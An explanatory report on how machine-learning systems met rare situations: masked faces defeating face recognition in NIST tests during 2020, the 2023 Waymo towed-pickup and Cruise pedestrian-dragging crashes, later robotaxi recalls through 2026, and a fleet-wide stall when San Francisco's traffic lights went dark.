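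Without masks, the most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people. With the masks that covered the most, around 70% of the face, the figure rose to about 5%. At a gate with 10,000 travellers a day, 500 people would need an officer instead of 30. Many algorithms with error rates below 1% on bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of the masked images. In the slides, one algorithm's error rate rose from 0.4% to 2.4%, while that of another, labelled "typical", rose from 1% to 43%.

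The more of the nose a mask covered, the more errors it caused. For the median algorithm, false non-matches rose about 10-fold with a mask below the nose, 25-fold with one in the usual position and 36-fold with one that reached almost to the eyes. Wide masks caused about twice as many errors as round ones. Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, and NIST did not know why.

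Masks mostly made false matches slightly rarer, usually by less than a factor of two, so the gates were no easier for an impostor to pass. The decrease was too small for operators to solve the problem by lowering the threshold. Lowering it more than slightly would have let strangers through more often than before people wore masks.

The usual remedy for a false non-match is to try again, which works if the person blinked or looked away. If 5% of attempts fail and the failures are independent, only 0.25% of people fail twice. But as Ngan and colleagues point out, a second attempt may not help when the failure is a systematic property of the algorithm, because the person is still wearing the mask.

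The drawn masks let NIST vary one feature at a time on millions of photos, but they fitted every face neatly and had no patterns or folds. A real black mask can also make a camera overexpose the skin around the eyes, which a drawn mask cannot do. The exact percentages might be different at a real airport, but a rise from 1% to 43% is much too large to attribute to the use of drawn masks.

### The algorithms that came after

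Four months later, NIST published results for 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, found that the median error rate on masked faces had fallen by around 25%. Some developers had cut their error rates by up to a factor of 10, and the October slides show one developer's rate falling from 43% to 5% by July 2020. NIST did not ask developers which algorithms they had adapted to masks, but improvements of that size are hard to explain without such adaptation.

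The best algorithms now failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, about as often as the best had failed on bare faces in mid-2017. However, one algorithm from before the pandemic had already reached a failure rate of 2.4% on faces with an ordinary mask. Progress in 2020 came mostly from weaker algorithms catching up, and many still had not. Some that did well on bare faces failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones.

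The follow-up also found that when both photos showed a mask, most algorithms accepted strangers 10 to 100 times more often, so a rate of one in 100,000 became one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Both photos could show a mask if an airport photographed passengers at check-in and used that picture at every later gate. Presumably the network confuses masked strangers because so much of each picture shows the same thing. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* warns that a stranger would be far more likely to unlock a phone if its saved picture showed a masked owner, so someone who registered again with a mask on to avoid being rejected would have made the phone less secure.

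Two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept false matches roughly constant with any combination of masked and unmasked photos. Ngan and colleagues sketch how a developer might achieve this. The software would check for a mask and store two templates for a bare face, one of the whole face and one of the area around the eyes. It would compare whole faces if neither photo showed a mask, and otherwise only the eye areas.

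Later results are much better. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by a company that takes part in the NIST test, reports the standings of December 2023, after 263 submissions. The best algorithm failed on 0.60% of masked faces and the best on bare faces failed on 0.13%, at a stricter threshold of one false match in a million. Neurotechnology's algorithm failed on 0.75% of masked faces. In the July 2020 test, it had failed on 34.5% of faces in a wide light-blue mask of normal height. The two tests mix the masks differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but the company had clearly solved most of the problem.

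### Masks before the pandemic

Developers of face recognition systems had long known about covered faces. In *A survey of face recognition techniques under occlusion*, Zeng, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers (2020) call recognition of partly hidden faces a long-standing problem and list masks alongside scarves, hats and sunglasses. They also describe MAFA, a dataset with many pictures of people in masks. Researchers used it mainly to train software to find faces, not to identify them, so Al-Shareefy and colleagues are roughly right that recognition datasets left out people in masks.

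Many people with allergies in Japan wear masks, and the electronics company NEC was already developing a face recognition system for them when the pandemic began, according to The Star's *Masks no obstacle for Japan's NEC facial recognition system* (2021). The pandemic led NEC to speed up this work. The system detects a mask and then uses the eyes and the area around them to identify the person, according to Dawn. NEC claimed an accuracy of more than 99.9% but did not give a NIST-style error rate for comparison.

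Other developers had an understandable reason to neglect the problem. People at a border or in front of their own phone want the software to recognise them, and before 2020 they could take off a scarf or mask. Ngan and colleagues write that earlier work on hidden faces had dealt with settings such as crime scenes, where people were trying to avoid recognition. Developers could reasonably assume that cooperative users would show their whole face until health rules required masks.

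### Whether the pandemic was a black swan

Taleb denies that the pandemic was a black swan. Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020) reports that he called it "a white swan" on Bloomberg television and said companies had no excuse for being unprepared. *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan* reports his view that the pandemic was wholly predictable and that he, Bill Gates and the journalist Laurie Garrett, among others, had predicted it.

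Vermeulen (2025), in *The black swan paradox*, finds this ironic because Taleb's own definition of a black swan includes looking predictable afterwards. Taleb's calling the pandemic predictable in 2020 therefore cannot count against the label. This objection works against people who called the pandemic predictable only after it began, but some warnings came earlier. The economist John Kay quotes a book that he and a co-author had delivered to their publisher in 2019, in which they told readers to expect an epidemic from "a virus which does not yet exist".

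The book did not say when the virus would come or what it would be like. Taleb (2020) considers this compatible with his view, since some kinds of events have stable, well-known properties even though nobody can predict the individual events. Aven gives a new kind of virus as an example of an unknown unknown. Aven and Kay can both be right, because plenty of people had thought of a pandemic but none of them had thought of this particular virus.

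A disaster researcher writing in The Conversation also objects to the label on practical grounds, arguing that treating the pandemic as astronomically rare gives an excuse to those responsible for preparing and makes them less likely to prepare for the next one. Ale and colleagues made the same complaint about bankers.

Vermeulen also observes that people disagree about whether "the event" is the outbreak or its consequences. For face recognition, this question matters more than the rest of the dispute, because the consequence that affected the software was that most people in a queue were wearing masks. A developer could have expected a pandemic without thinking of masked queues. NEC prepared for masks, which did not require expecting a pandemic.

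### A lasting change and a single odd input

The algorithms were as bad at masks in 2019 as in 2020. Hardly anyone noticed, because so few users wore them. If a share m of users wear masks, the overall rate of false non-matches is

(1 − m) × (rate without masks) + m × (rate with masks).

For the algorithm that went from 1% to 43%, the overall error rate is 1.4% when one user in 100 wears a mask and 38.8% when 90 in 100 do. An operator who watched only the average would have seen almost no sign of the weakness in the first case. A masked face is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the training data. Such inputs were isolated oddities in 2019 but became normal in 2020, for every copy of the software at once.

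Retraining works well against a lasting change of this kind. Examples of masked faces are plentiful, and developers can make more by drawing masks on photos they already have, as NIST did. The labels stay correct because a mask doesn't change a person's identity. Most importantly, future users will look like the new examples, so retraining helps at every gate.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones*, tested masked face recognition for airport security checks, where they say many passengers still wear masks. One type of network, trained without masked faces, recognised 72.6% of masked people at a threshold that let through one stranger in 10,000. A version trained on data with 15% masked faces recognised 84.8%, while accuracy on bare faces hardly changed, going from 98.3% to 98.2%. The researchers also adjusted the learning rate, which controls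 how fast the network changes during training, so the masks may not account for the whole gain. A larger network improved from 80.9% to 90.1% on masked faces.

Retraining helps much less with a single odd input. Serve could add the Los Angeles goat to its training data, and its robots would then cope with goats, but the next surprise will probably be something else. Zeng and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect a training set with every possible occlusion, since a hand, a scarf or any random object can hide any part of a face. In 2020, though, developers needed to cover only one occlusion, and everybody knew it was the mask.

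Even when a change lasts, developers need time to adapt the software and cannot fully restore its accuracy. In 2023, the best error rate on masked faces was still more than four times the best rate on unmasked faces, because training cannot recover the part of the face that a mask hides. Operators also had to manage for months before better software arrived, and an algorithm improves only if someone updates it.

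### Surprise, harm and the right action

The masks surprised developers who had assumed bare faces, and the operators and travellers who relied on their software, but not NEC or researchers on occlusion. For most developers, masked users were probably an event judged negligible, since anyone who works on face recognition knows that masks exist. For a team that had never considered them, they were an unknown known, which the team could have learned about from existing research or from seeing travellers at a Japanese railway station in hay fever season. Few people seem to have expected nearly all users to start wearing masks at once.

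The harm in this case was not on the scale of a black swan. The pandemic was a catastrophe, but face recognition did not cause it, so the pandemic's harm should not count here. The software mostly caused inconvenience. A traveller whom the gate rejected could go to an officer, and a phone's owner could type a code. Pulling down a mask in a crowded hall carried some risk of infection, though NIST measured only error rates, not illness. The higher rate of false matches between two masked photos was potentially more serious because it could let an impostor in, but this was a laboratory finding, not a report of break-ins.

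This case is a stronger example of an emergent event than covered faces alone would suggest. The virus led governments to require masks, while stored passport photos still showed bare faces and operators kept their old thresholds. The virus also made people want to avoid touching things. NEC told ID Tech Wire that touchless verification had become extremely important, so demand for face recognition was growing just as the software was becoming less accurate.

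The right action for the gate was to detect that too little of the face was visible and offer another way through, such as calling an officer or asking the traveller to pull the mask below the nose for a moment. NIST had the second option in mind when it included low masks in its test. Wrongly staying shut was safer than wrongly opening, as long as an officer was nearby. It would have been a mistake to lower the threshold to keep the queue moving, or to replace the stored photos with masked ones, without first checking how often the software would then confuse one masked person with another.

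## Two robotaxi crashes that began with rare road situations, 2023

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a driver. In late 2023, Waymo and Cruise, the two companies then running robotaxis in American cities, both had crashes that began with rare road situations. In Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. In San Francisco, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom another driver had just hit, then dragged her along the street.

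### The towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared center turn lane, which is not meant for through traffic. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left side touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup, which was still at an angle.

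Neither car had passengers, both were going only a little faster than the pickup, and nobody was injured. The details come from Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator.

The recall report states that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were pointing to one side, which explains the odd angle. Since the pickup was travelling backwards, this was its front axle, the one that steers.

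Wheels roll only in the direction they point. Let ψ be the angle between the pickup and the road, δ the angle of its wheels relative to its body, L the distance from the hitch to the wheels, and v the speed of the tow truck. If the tow truck drives straight, the pickup's angle changes at the rate

dψ/dt = −(v / (L cos δ)) × sin(ψ + δ).

With straight wheels (δ = 0), the angle shrinks to zero. If L is 3.5 metres, a trailer that starts at 20° reaches about 1° after 10 metres. With the wheels turned by 20°, the pickup settles at 20° in the opposite direction, because its wheels point along the road only at that angle. It stays there while the tow truck drives straight, and the pickup's wheels run about 1.2 metres to one side of the hitch. This matches Waymo's description of a persistent angle and a towed vehicle that persistently fails to follow behind the one in front.

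### Predicting motion from orientation

Tracking software estimates the position, speed v and heading θ of each nearby vehicle. The simplest forecast assumes that a vehicle will keep going the way it points. With x measured along the road and y across it, the position after t seconds is

x = x₀ + v t cos θ and y = y₀ + v t sin θ.

This works well for ordinary traffic, because cars hardly ever slide sideways. Orientation also gives early warning of a lane change, since a car turns towards the new lane before it has moved far. Software that learns to predict from recorded traffic will tend to learn this link between orientation and movement.

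Suppose the pickup is moving at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) and points 20° away from the direction of the road. The forecast puts it 9.4 metres further along the road after one second and 3.4 metres to the side, about the width of a lane. In fact it moves 10 metres forward and stays in its lane. A robotaxi behind it could predict that the lane will clear and therefore not slow down. One second later the pickup is still in the lane, and the new forecast again puts it outside. An ordinary trailer at that speed would have straightened out in about a second, which would have ended the error.

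Waymo writes that its cars "incorrectly predicted the future motion" of the pickup because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The company has not published the path its software predicted. The cars may have driven on because the software predicted that the pickup would swing fully into the turn lane, but this is a guess. The pickup was also facing backwards, which may have contributed to the error because it would have looked like a vehicle reversing at the speed of traffic.

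A tracker can also work out a vehicle's direction of travel from its successive positions rather than its orientation. This would have given the correct direction in Phoenix, but it is noisy over short times. A vehicle at 10 metres a second moves one metre in a tenth of a second, so a 10-centimetre sideways error in its measured position changes the apparent direction by about 6°. Designers therefore have good reason to use orientation, provided the software detects when the two directions disagree for several seconds.

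### The software update

Waymo began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January 2024, so the recall in February required no further repairs. The update was meant to correct the software's predictions for vehicles towed in this way, but Waymo has not explained how, and the recall form has no entry under "Description of the Cause".

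Waymo's engineers could have added a rule that treats a tow truck and its load as one linked vehicle, or they could have made the software rely on a vehicle's measured motion over its orientation whenever the two keep conflicting. Only the second fix would also help with a car sliding sideways on ice.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light at 5th and Market Streets. Cruise (2024) published an investigation of what happened next, carried out for the company by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an engineering annex by the consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, cautions that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the annex is heavily redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two documents' timelines.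 Koopman had no separate data, so his disagreements with Exponent are about how to interpret the same evidence.

After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, with oncoming traffic blocking her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
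|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres before the point of impact | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 31 km/h |
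| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop | 0 km/h |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her | up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on | 0 km/h |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) records. The Nissan's driver fled.

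### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if its software had commanded braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The software commanded braking about half a second after she landed, which left time to slow the car by less than 1 km/h.

Exponent nevertheless concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This seems inconsistent with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the deadline for braking. Koopman more convincingly writes that physics did not rule out stopping in time. A human driver would have had a harder task. Exponent allows a person 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available.

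The robotaxi's software had the information to react earlier. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the paths the software predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But the planner only checked whether either one would cross the robotaxi's own path. It did not account for the two hitting each other, or for where the pedestrian might end up if they did.

Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating while the pedestrian was still in its lane. Its speed more than doubled in 2.6 seconds because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. California's rules require a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise take care, even when the pedestrian is crossing against the signal. A slower car would have had more room to stop when the prediction no longer applied.

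After the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi's perception system tracked her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi braked because it detected an unidentified object in the road ahead, and its designers had programmed it to treat such objects as possible people.

### Why it pulled over with a person underneath

The second movement came from a chain of errors that began at the moment of impact. The car correctly detected a collision, and its software then used the tracked object's position just before contact to determine where on the car it had happened. The pedestrian was lying so low and so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

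Cruise had programmed its cars to respond differently to different collisions. After a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. The apparently less severe side impact instead triggered an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over to the edge of the road.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could also have stayed there under that rule. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not recognise the location as an acceptable place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It would apparently have stayed still if either the impact location or the map had been correct.

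According to Exponent, the system's failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated every object other than a motor vehicle as if it might be a person. The software had allowed for the possibility that the car had hit somebody, but it got that person's location wrong.

The system never identified the trapped pedestrian, although a left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car stopped because her body was resisting its motion. One wheel began to spin, the wheel speeds no longer matched, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software entered a fault state that stopped the car. Without the fault state, Koopman writes, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

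Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then, so they could not have prevented the movement.

### When a normally safe response causes harm

Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as a way to minimise safety risks and other disruption. The car was trying to reach what is technically called a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite its name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the option with the least risk.

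Some assumed figures show how quickly the balance can change. Suppose a car that stays in its lane at night has a 1 in 1,000 chance of another vehicle running into it before help arrives, and that dragging a trapped person does ten times as much harm as such a crash. If p is the chance that somebody is underneath, pulling over is better only when

10 × p < 1/1,000, or p < 1/10,000.

After a scrape with another car's mirror, p may well be that low, but it is surely higher after a collision with something that might be a pedestrian, even if the software classifies the contact as a side impact. The car could have waited the few seconds a remote operator needed to look at the video, and the risk of a crash from behind in that time is much smaller than the 1 in 1,000 assumed here. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures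 that could have prevented the dragging, along with keeping a safety driver in the car.

Cruise recalled 950 systems to update the software that detects collisions. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company wrote that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. It also estimated that the old software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by then. If such events are independent, the chance of at least one in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so a collision by that point was unlikely but not astonishing.

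Separately from the technical failure, Cruise did not point out the dragging to regulators when it briefed them the day after the crash. On 24 October, California suspended the company's permit to operate without drivers.

### The five questions for both crashes

The towed pickup's motion evidently surprised Waymo's engineers, but it was probably an unknown known. Tow-truck drivers would have recognized it, since anyone who tows a vehicle with its wheels turned can see it travel at an angle. Waymo also had a published warning that linked vehicles are difficult to predict. In March 2023 a Cruise car had run into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the rear section of the bus had hidden the front section, and the software predicted the bus's motion as if the front were still moving forward and pulling the rear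 along. The pickup crash had a different mechanism, so the warning was only a general one. Waymo later called the towed pickup "exceptionally rare", but nothing shows that it had considered and dismissed the possibility beforehand.

At Cruise, the surprise came more from the combination of events. Its engineers had planned for collisions with pedestrians, and they knew that cars sometimes throw people. According to Koopman, staff afterwards called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Yet Cruise took only about three weeks to estimate, from driving records and simulations, how often the failure would recur. It could have done much of that work before the crash had anyone asked what the car would do with a person lying in front of it. Crash investigators and ambulance crews know that people get trapped under cars, so this too was most likely an unknown known.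 If Cruise had calculated the rate in advance and accepted it, the crash would have been closer to a perfect storm.

The Phoenix crash caused minor damage to vehicles. In San Francisco, a woman was severely injured. Two collisions had already hurt her before the dragging added to the harm, but published accounts do not separate the injuries caused by each. If a single serious injury is enough, the Cruise crash is a black swan for Cruise under Aven's definition. It would hardly be one under Taleb's, which requires an extreme impact.

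The pickup was essentially one strange object for the Waymo cars to avoid, although several circumstances had made it strange, including its turned wheels and a tow truck in the wrong lane. The second collision added little, because another car running the same software hit the same pickup. The Cruise crash was emergent in a much stronger sense, because it depended on the combination of a pedestrian stuck in the road, a driver who did not brake, a fall into the next lane, a raised leg and a wrong label on a map. Each of these is easy to imagine alone, and most of them are familiar to anyone who works on road safety.

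In Phoenix, the cars should have slowed down and stayed behind the pickup, which was in plain view. Keeping a greater distance from a vehicle that repeatedly departed from its predicted path would have been enough, whatever the reason for the pickup's angle. The Cruise car should have braked when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and after its own impact it should have stayed still until a person had checked the scene. Staying still was easier to get right because it required neither a fast reaction nor a correct identification.

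### Similar failures in 2025 and 2026

Robotaxis have continued to mispredict how other vehicles will move. On 8 April 2025, a robotaxi from Zoox, another American operator, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how a car could creep out of a driveway and stop, while the robotaxi made an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane and planned its path accordingly. As in Phoenix, the software seems to have relied on one forecast when it should have prepared for several.

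Detecting people close to the car has also remained difficult. One month later, in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell next to it. The robotaxi started to move but did not touch the rider again, and the crash caused only minor injuries. Zoox acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that at very low speeds its cars might not detect a person lying in certain places right beside them. The incident resembled the second half of the Cruise crash, which had become public 19 months earlier. Zoox stopped its driverless cars until it had changed the software.

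TribLive reports a similar failure in San Francisco in late 2025. A cat called KitKat had been under a Waymo car for several seconds when the car pulled away and crushed it, while a woman crouched beside the car. Yicai Global's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* reports that a robotaxi hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou on 6 December 2025 and trapped one underneath. The authorities had not yet released an accident report, so it was unclear whether the car had moved after the impact.

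A crash in Dallas in August 2026 began the same way as the Cruise crash. A car hit a man who was crossing the street and pushed him into an oncoming Waymo, and he later died in hospital, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Alvarez (2026) writes in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the unoccupied robotaxi had slowed, and police said that it stopped. Neither account mentions dragging. A month earlier in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and sent the bicycle into the front of a stationary Waymo, according to the company's crash report, which The Machine Record reproduces. Operators of large fleets evidently must expect collisions that throw a person or an object towards a robotaxi.

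Robotaxis can react faster than the Cruise car did. In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school, and a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. These are Waymo's figures, reported in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). The Waymo lost almost 90% of its kinetic energy before impact, whereas the Cruise car had lost about 5% when it hit the pedestrian. The comparison somewhat favors Waymo, because its sensors had a clear view of a child on foot and did not have to track a person tumbling off another car.

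Normally helpful responses have also continued to cause problems. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car waiting for a stopped school bus could treat itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (June 2026) gives a similar reason for cars entering freeway construction zones at speed. The cars could prioritise avoiding other hazards too highly, or fail to recognise the zone.

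Other recalls that year concerned situations that individual drivers rarely meet but road authorities handle routinely. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that the company issued two more recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand.

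An update does not always fix the problem. According to The Machine Record, NHTSA began to examine on 6 November 2026 whether Waymo's school-bus fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the company said the fix was fully installed. Stopped school buses are common enough for a failed fix to show up within a year. A failed fix for the Cruise fault could have gone unnoticed for much longer, because there would be only one event in 10 million to 100 million miles.

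## Unforeseen situations that arise from a whole fleet, 2025 and 2026

In Phoenix, two Waymo cars made the same mistake about the same truck, but neither caused the other's crash. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars delayed each other when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city on 20 December 2025. Many cars requested help from the same small group of people and waited in the road for an answer.

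Each car followed a rule reasonable for a car on its own. A single car tested at a dark traffic light would have stopped, requested confirmation, received it within moments and driven on. The jam came from the interaction of many cars, so it was emergent in the strict sense.

### Why the cars requested confirmation

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn. In some cases, the software also asks a remote supervisor for confirmation and keeps the car stopped until the reply arrives. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that this caution prevents a car from entering an intersection when it shouldn't. Presumably, one danger is that the software mistakes a working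 red light for a dark one.

At a January hearing, Waymo's lawyer said the company had deliberately biased the rule towards requesting confirmation in the early stages of deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller power cuts (California Public Utilities Commission, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026).

Waymo's remote supervisors answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one supervisor for every 43 cars.

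### The afternoon of 20 December

Most of this timeline comes from Waymo's filing and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The mayor's message appears in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
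| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual volume |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
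| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stalled cars reach their peak |

Waymo writes that its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, but the city's dispatchers began calling the company's hotline for emergency crews around 3 p.m. Both accounts could be true if a few cars stalled early and the great majority of the requests came later. The sun set just before 5 p.m. that day, so unlit streets may have lowered the software's confidence in its detections, but Waymo has not said so.

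Waymo attributes the suspension to worsening traffic. Mayor Daniel Lurie, quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), said he had asked Waymo to take its cars off the road and that it had complied. His text message arrived nine minutes before the suspension and may have hastened it.

### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blacked-out area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help, an average of 1.9 per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both report this count of stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo has not published how many different cars made these stops.

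Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. That is plausible, but without a figure for a normal Saturday, nobody outside the company can tell how many. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency crews moved two, but the city's records show that crews moved cars in at least four incidents.

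The durations of the stops remain confidential. If every stop had lasted only the two-minute minimum, the total would be 53 hours, but some lasted far longer. A stalled car delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this count too low because staff put more urgent work ahead of paperwork.

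Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The power cut therefore overloaded both Waymo's help for its cars and the hotline that emergency crews needed to have stalled cars moved.

### A queue that works until everyone joins it

Seven American companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often robotaxis need remote help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The following example therefore uses assumed numbers.

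A company has 400 cars on the road and 10 remote supervisors, a ratio close to Waymo's. Each supervisor takes one minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 10 per minute. On a normal day each car sends a request every 80 minutes, so 400/80 = 5 requests arrive per minute.

Call centres use the Erlang C formula to calculate how likely a caller is to wait, and Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote help for cars. Let N be the number of supervisors and A the number of requests that arrive in the time it takes to answer one. The probability of waiting is

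C = B / (S + B),

where B = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A), and S is the sum of Aⁱ/i! for i from 0 to N − 1.

With N = 10 and A = 5, B is 5.4, S is 143.7 and C is 0.036. Fewer than four requests in 100 have to wait, and their average wait is 12 seconds. A manager would see no reason in these figures to hire anyone.

Then the power fails across the whole area, and each car needs confirmation after every 10 minutes of driving. Requests arrive at 40 a minute, four times as many as the supervisors can answer. The formula no longer applies, because it requires A to be smaller than N.

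The queue grows by 30 cars a minute at first, then more slowly, because waiting cars send no new requests. After 10 minutes, about 190 cars are standing. The queue levels off with 300 of the 400 cars standing in the road. At that point the 10 supervisors, who together answer 10 requests a minute, reach each car once every 40 minutes, so each car drives for 10 minutes and then stands for 30.

Doubling the staff would still leave 200 cars stopped. Answering every request promptly would take at least 37 supervisors, nearly four times the number that was ample the day before. Supervisors might save time by handling several requests at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, found this feasible within limits, but its operators were alert and rested.

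Goodall made a similar point about the United States 17 months before the power cut. If every vehicle in the country drove itself and needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and the national workforce could not handle them if they all needed help at once.

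The number of independent requests for remote help varies proportionally less in a larger fleet. If 100 arrive in an average hour, the number typically varies by about 10, or 10%. If 10,000 arrive, it varies by about 100, or 1%. A growing company can therefore keep a smaller percentage of spare staff, as long as the requests stay independent. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied remote help when requests arrive in large batches, and in their model the staff has to grow in proportion to batch size. The power cut made requests that would normally be separate arrive much more like a batch.

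The example leaves out that robotaxis on real streets can block one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed this in pictures of the jam. A supervisor's answer doesn't help a car stuck behind another that is still waiting for one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that a company that prioritizes requests badly could therefore face much longer delays than a staff shortage alone would cause. He also considered lost wireless connections and cars not following the advice they received, but Waymo's later filing supports overload as the explanation.

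A queue also remains for a while after its cause ends. In the example, a backlog of 300 requests takes half an hour to clear even if no new ones arrive. In San Francisco, new requests probably kept arriving after Waymo suspended service, because cars returning to a depot still had to cross dark intersections. That would help explain why reports peaked after 6 p.m.

### What Waymo changed

Three days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) announced an update that would give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". By late January the company could mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights.

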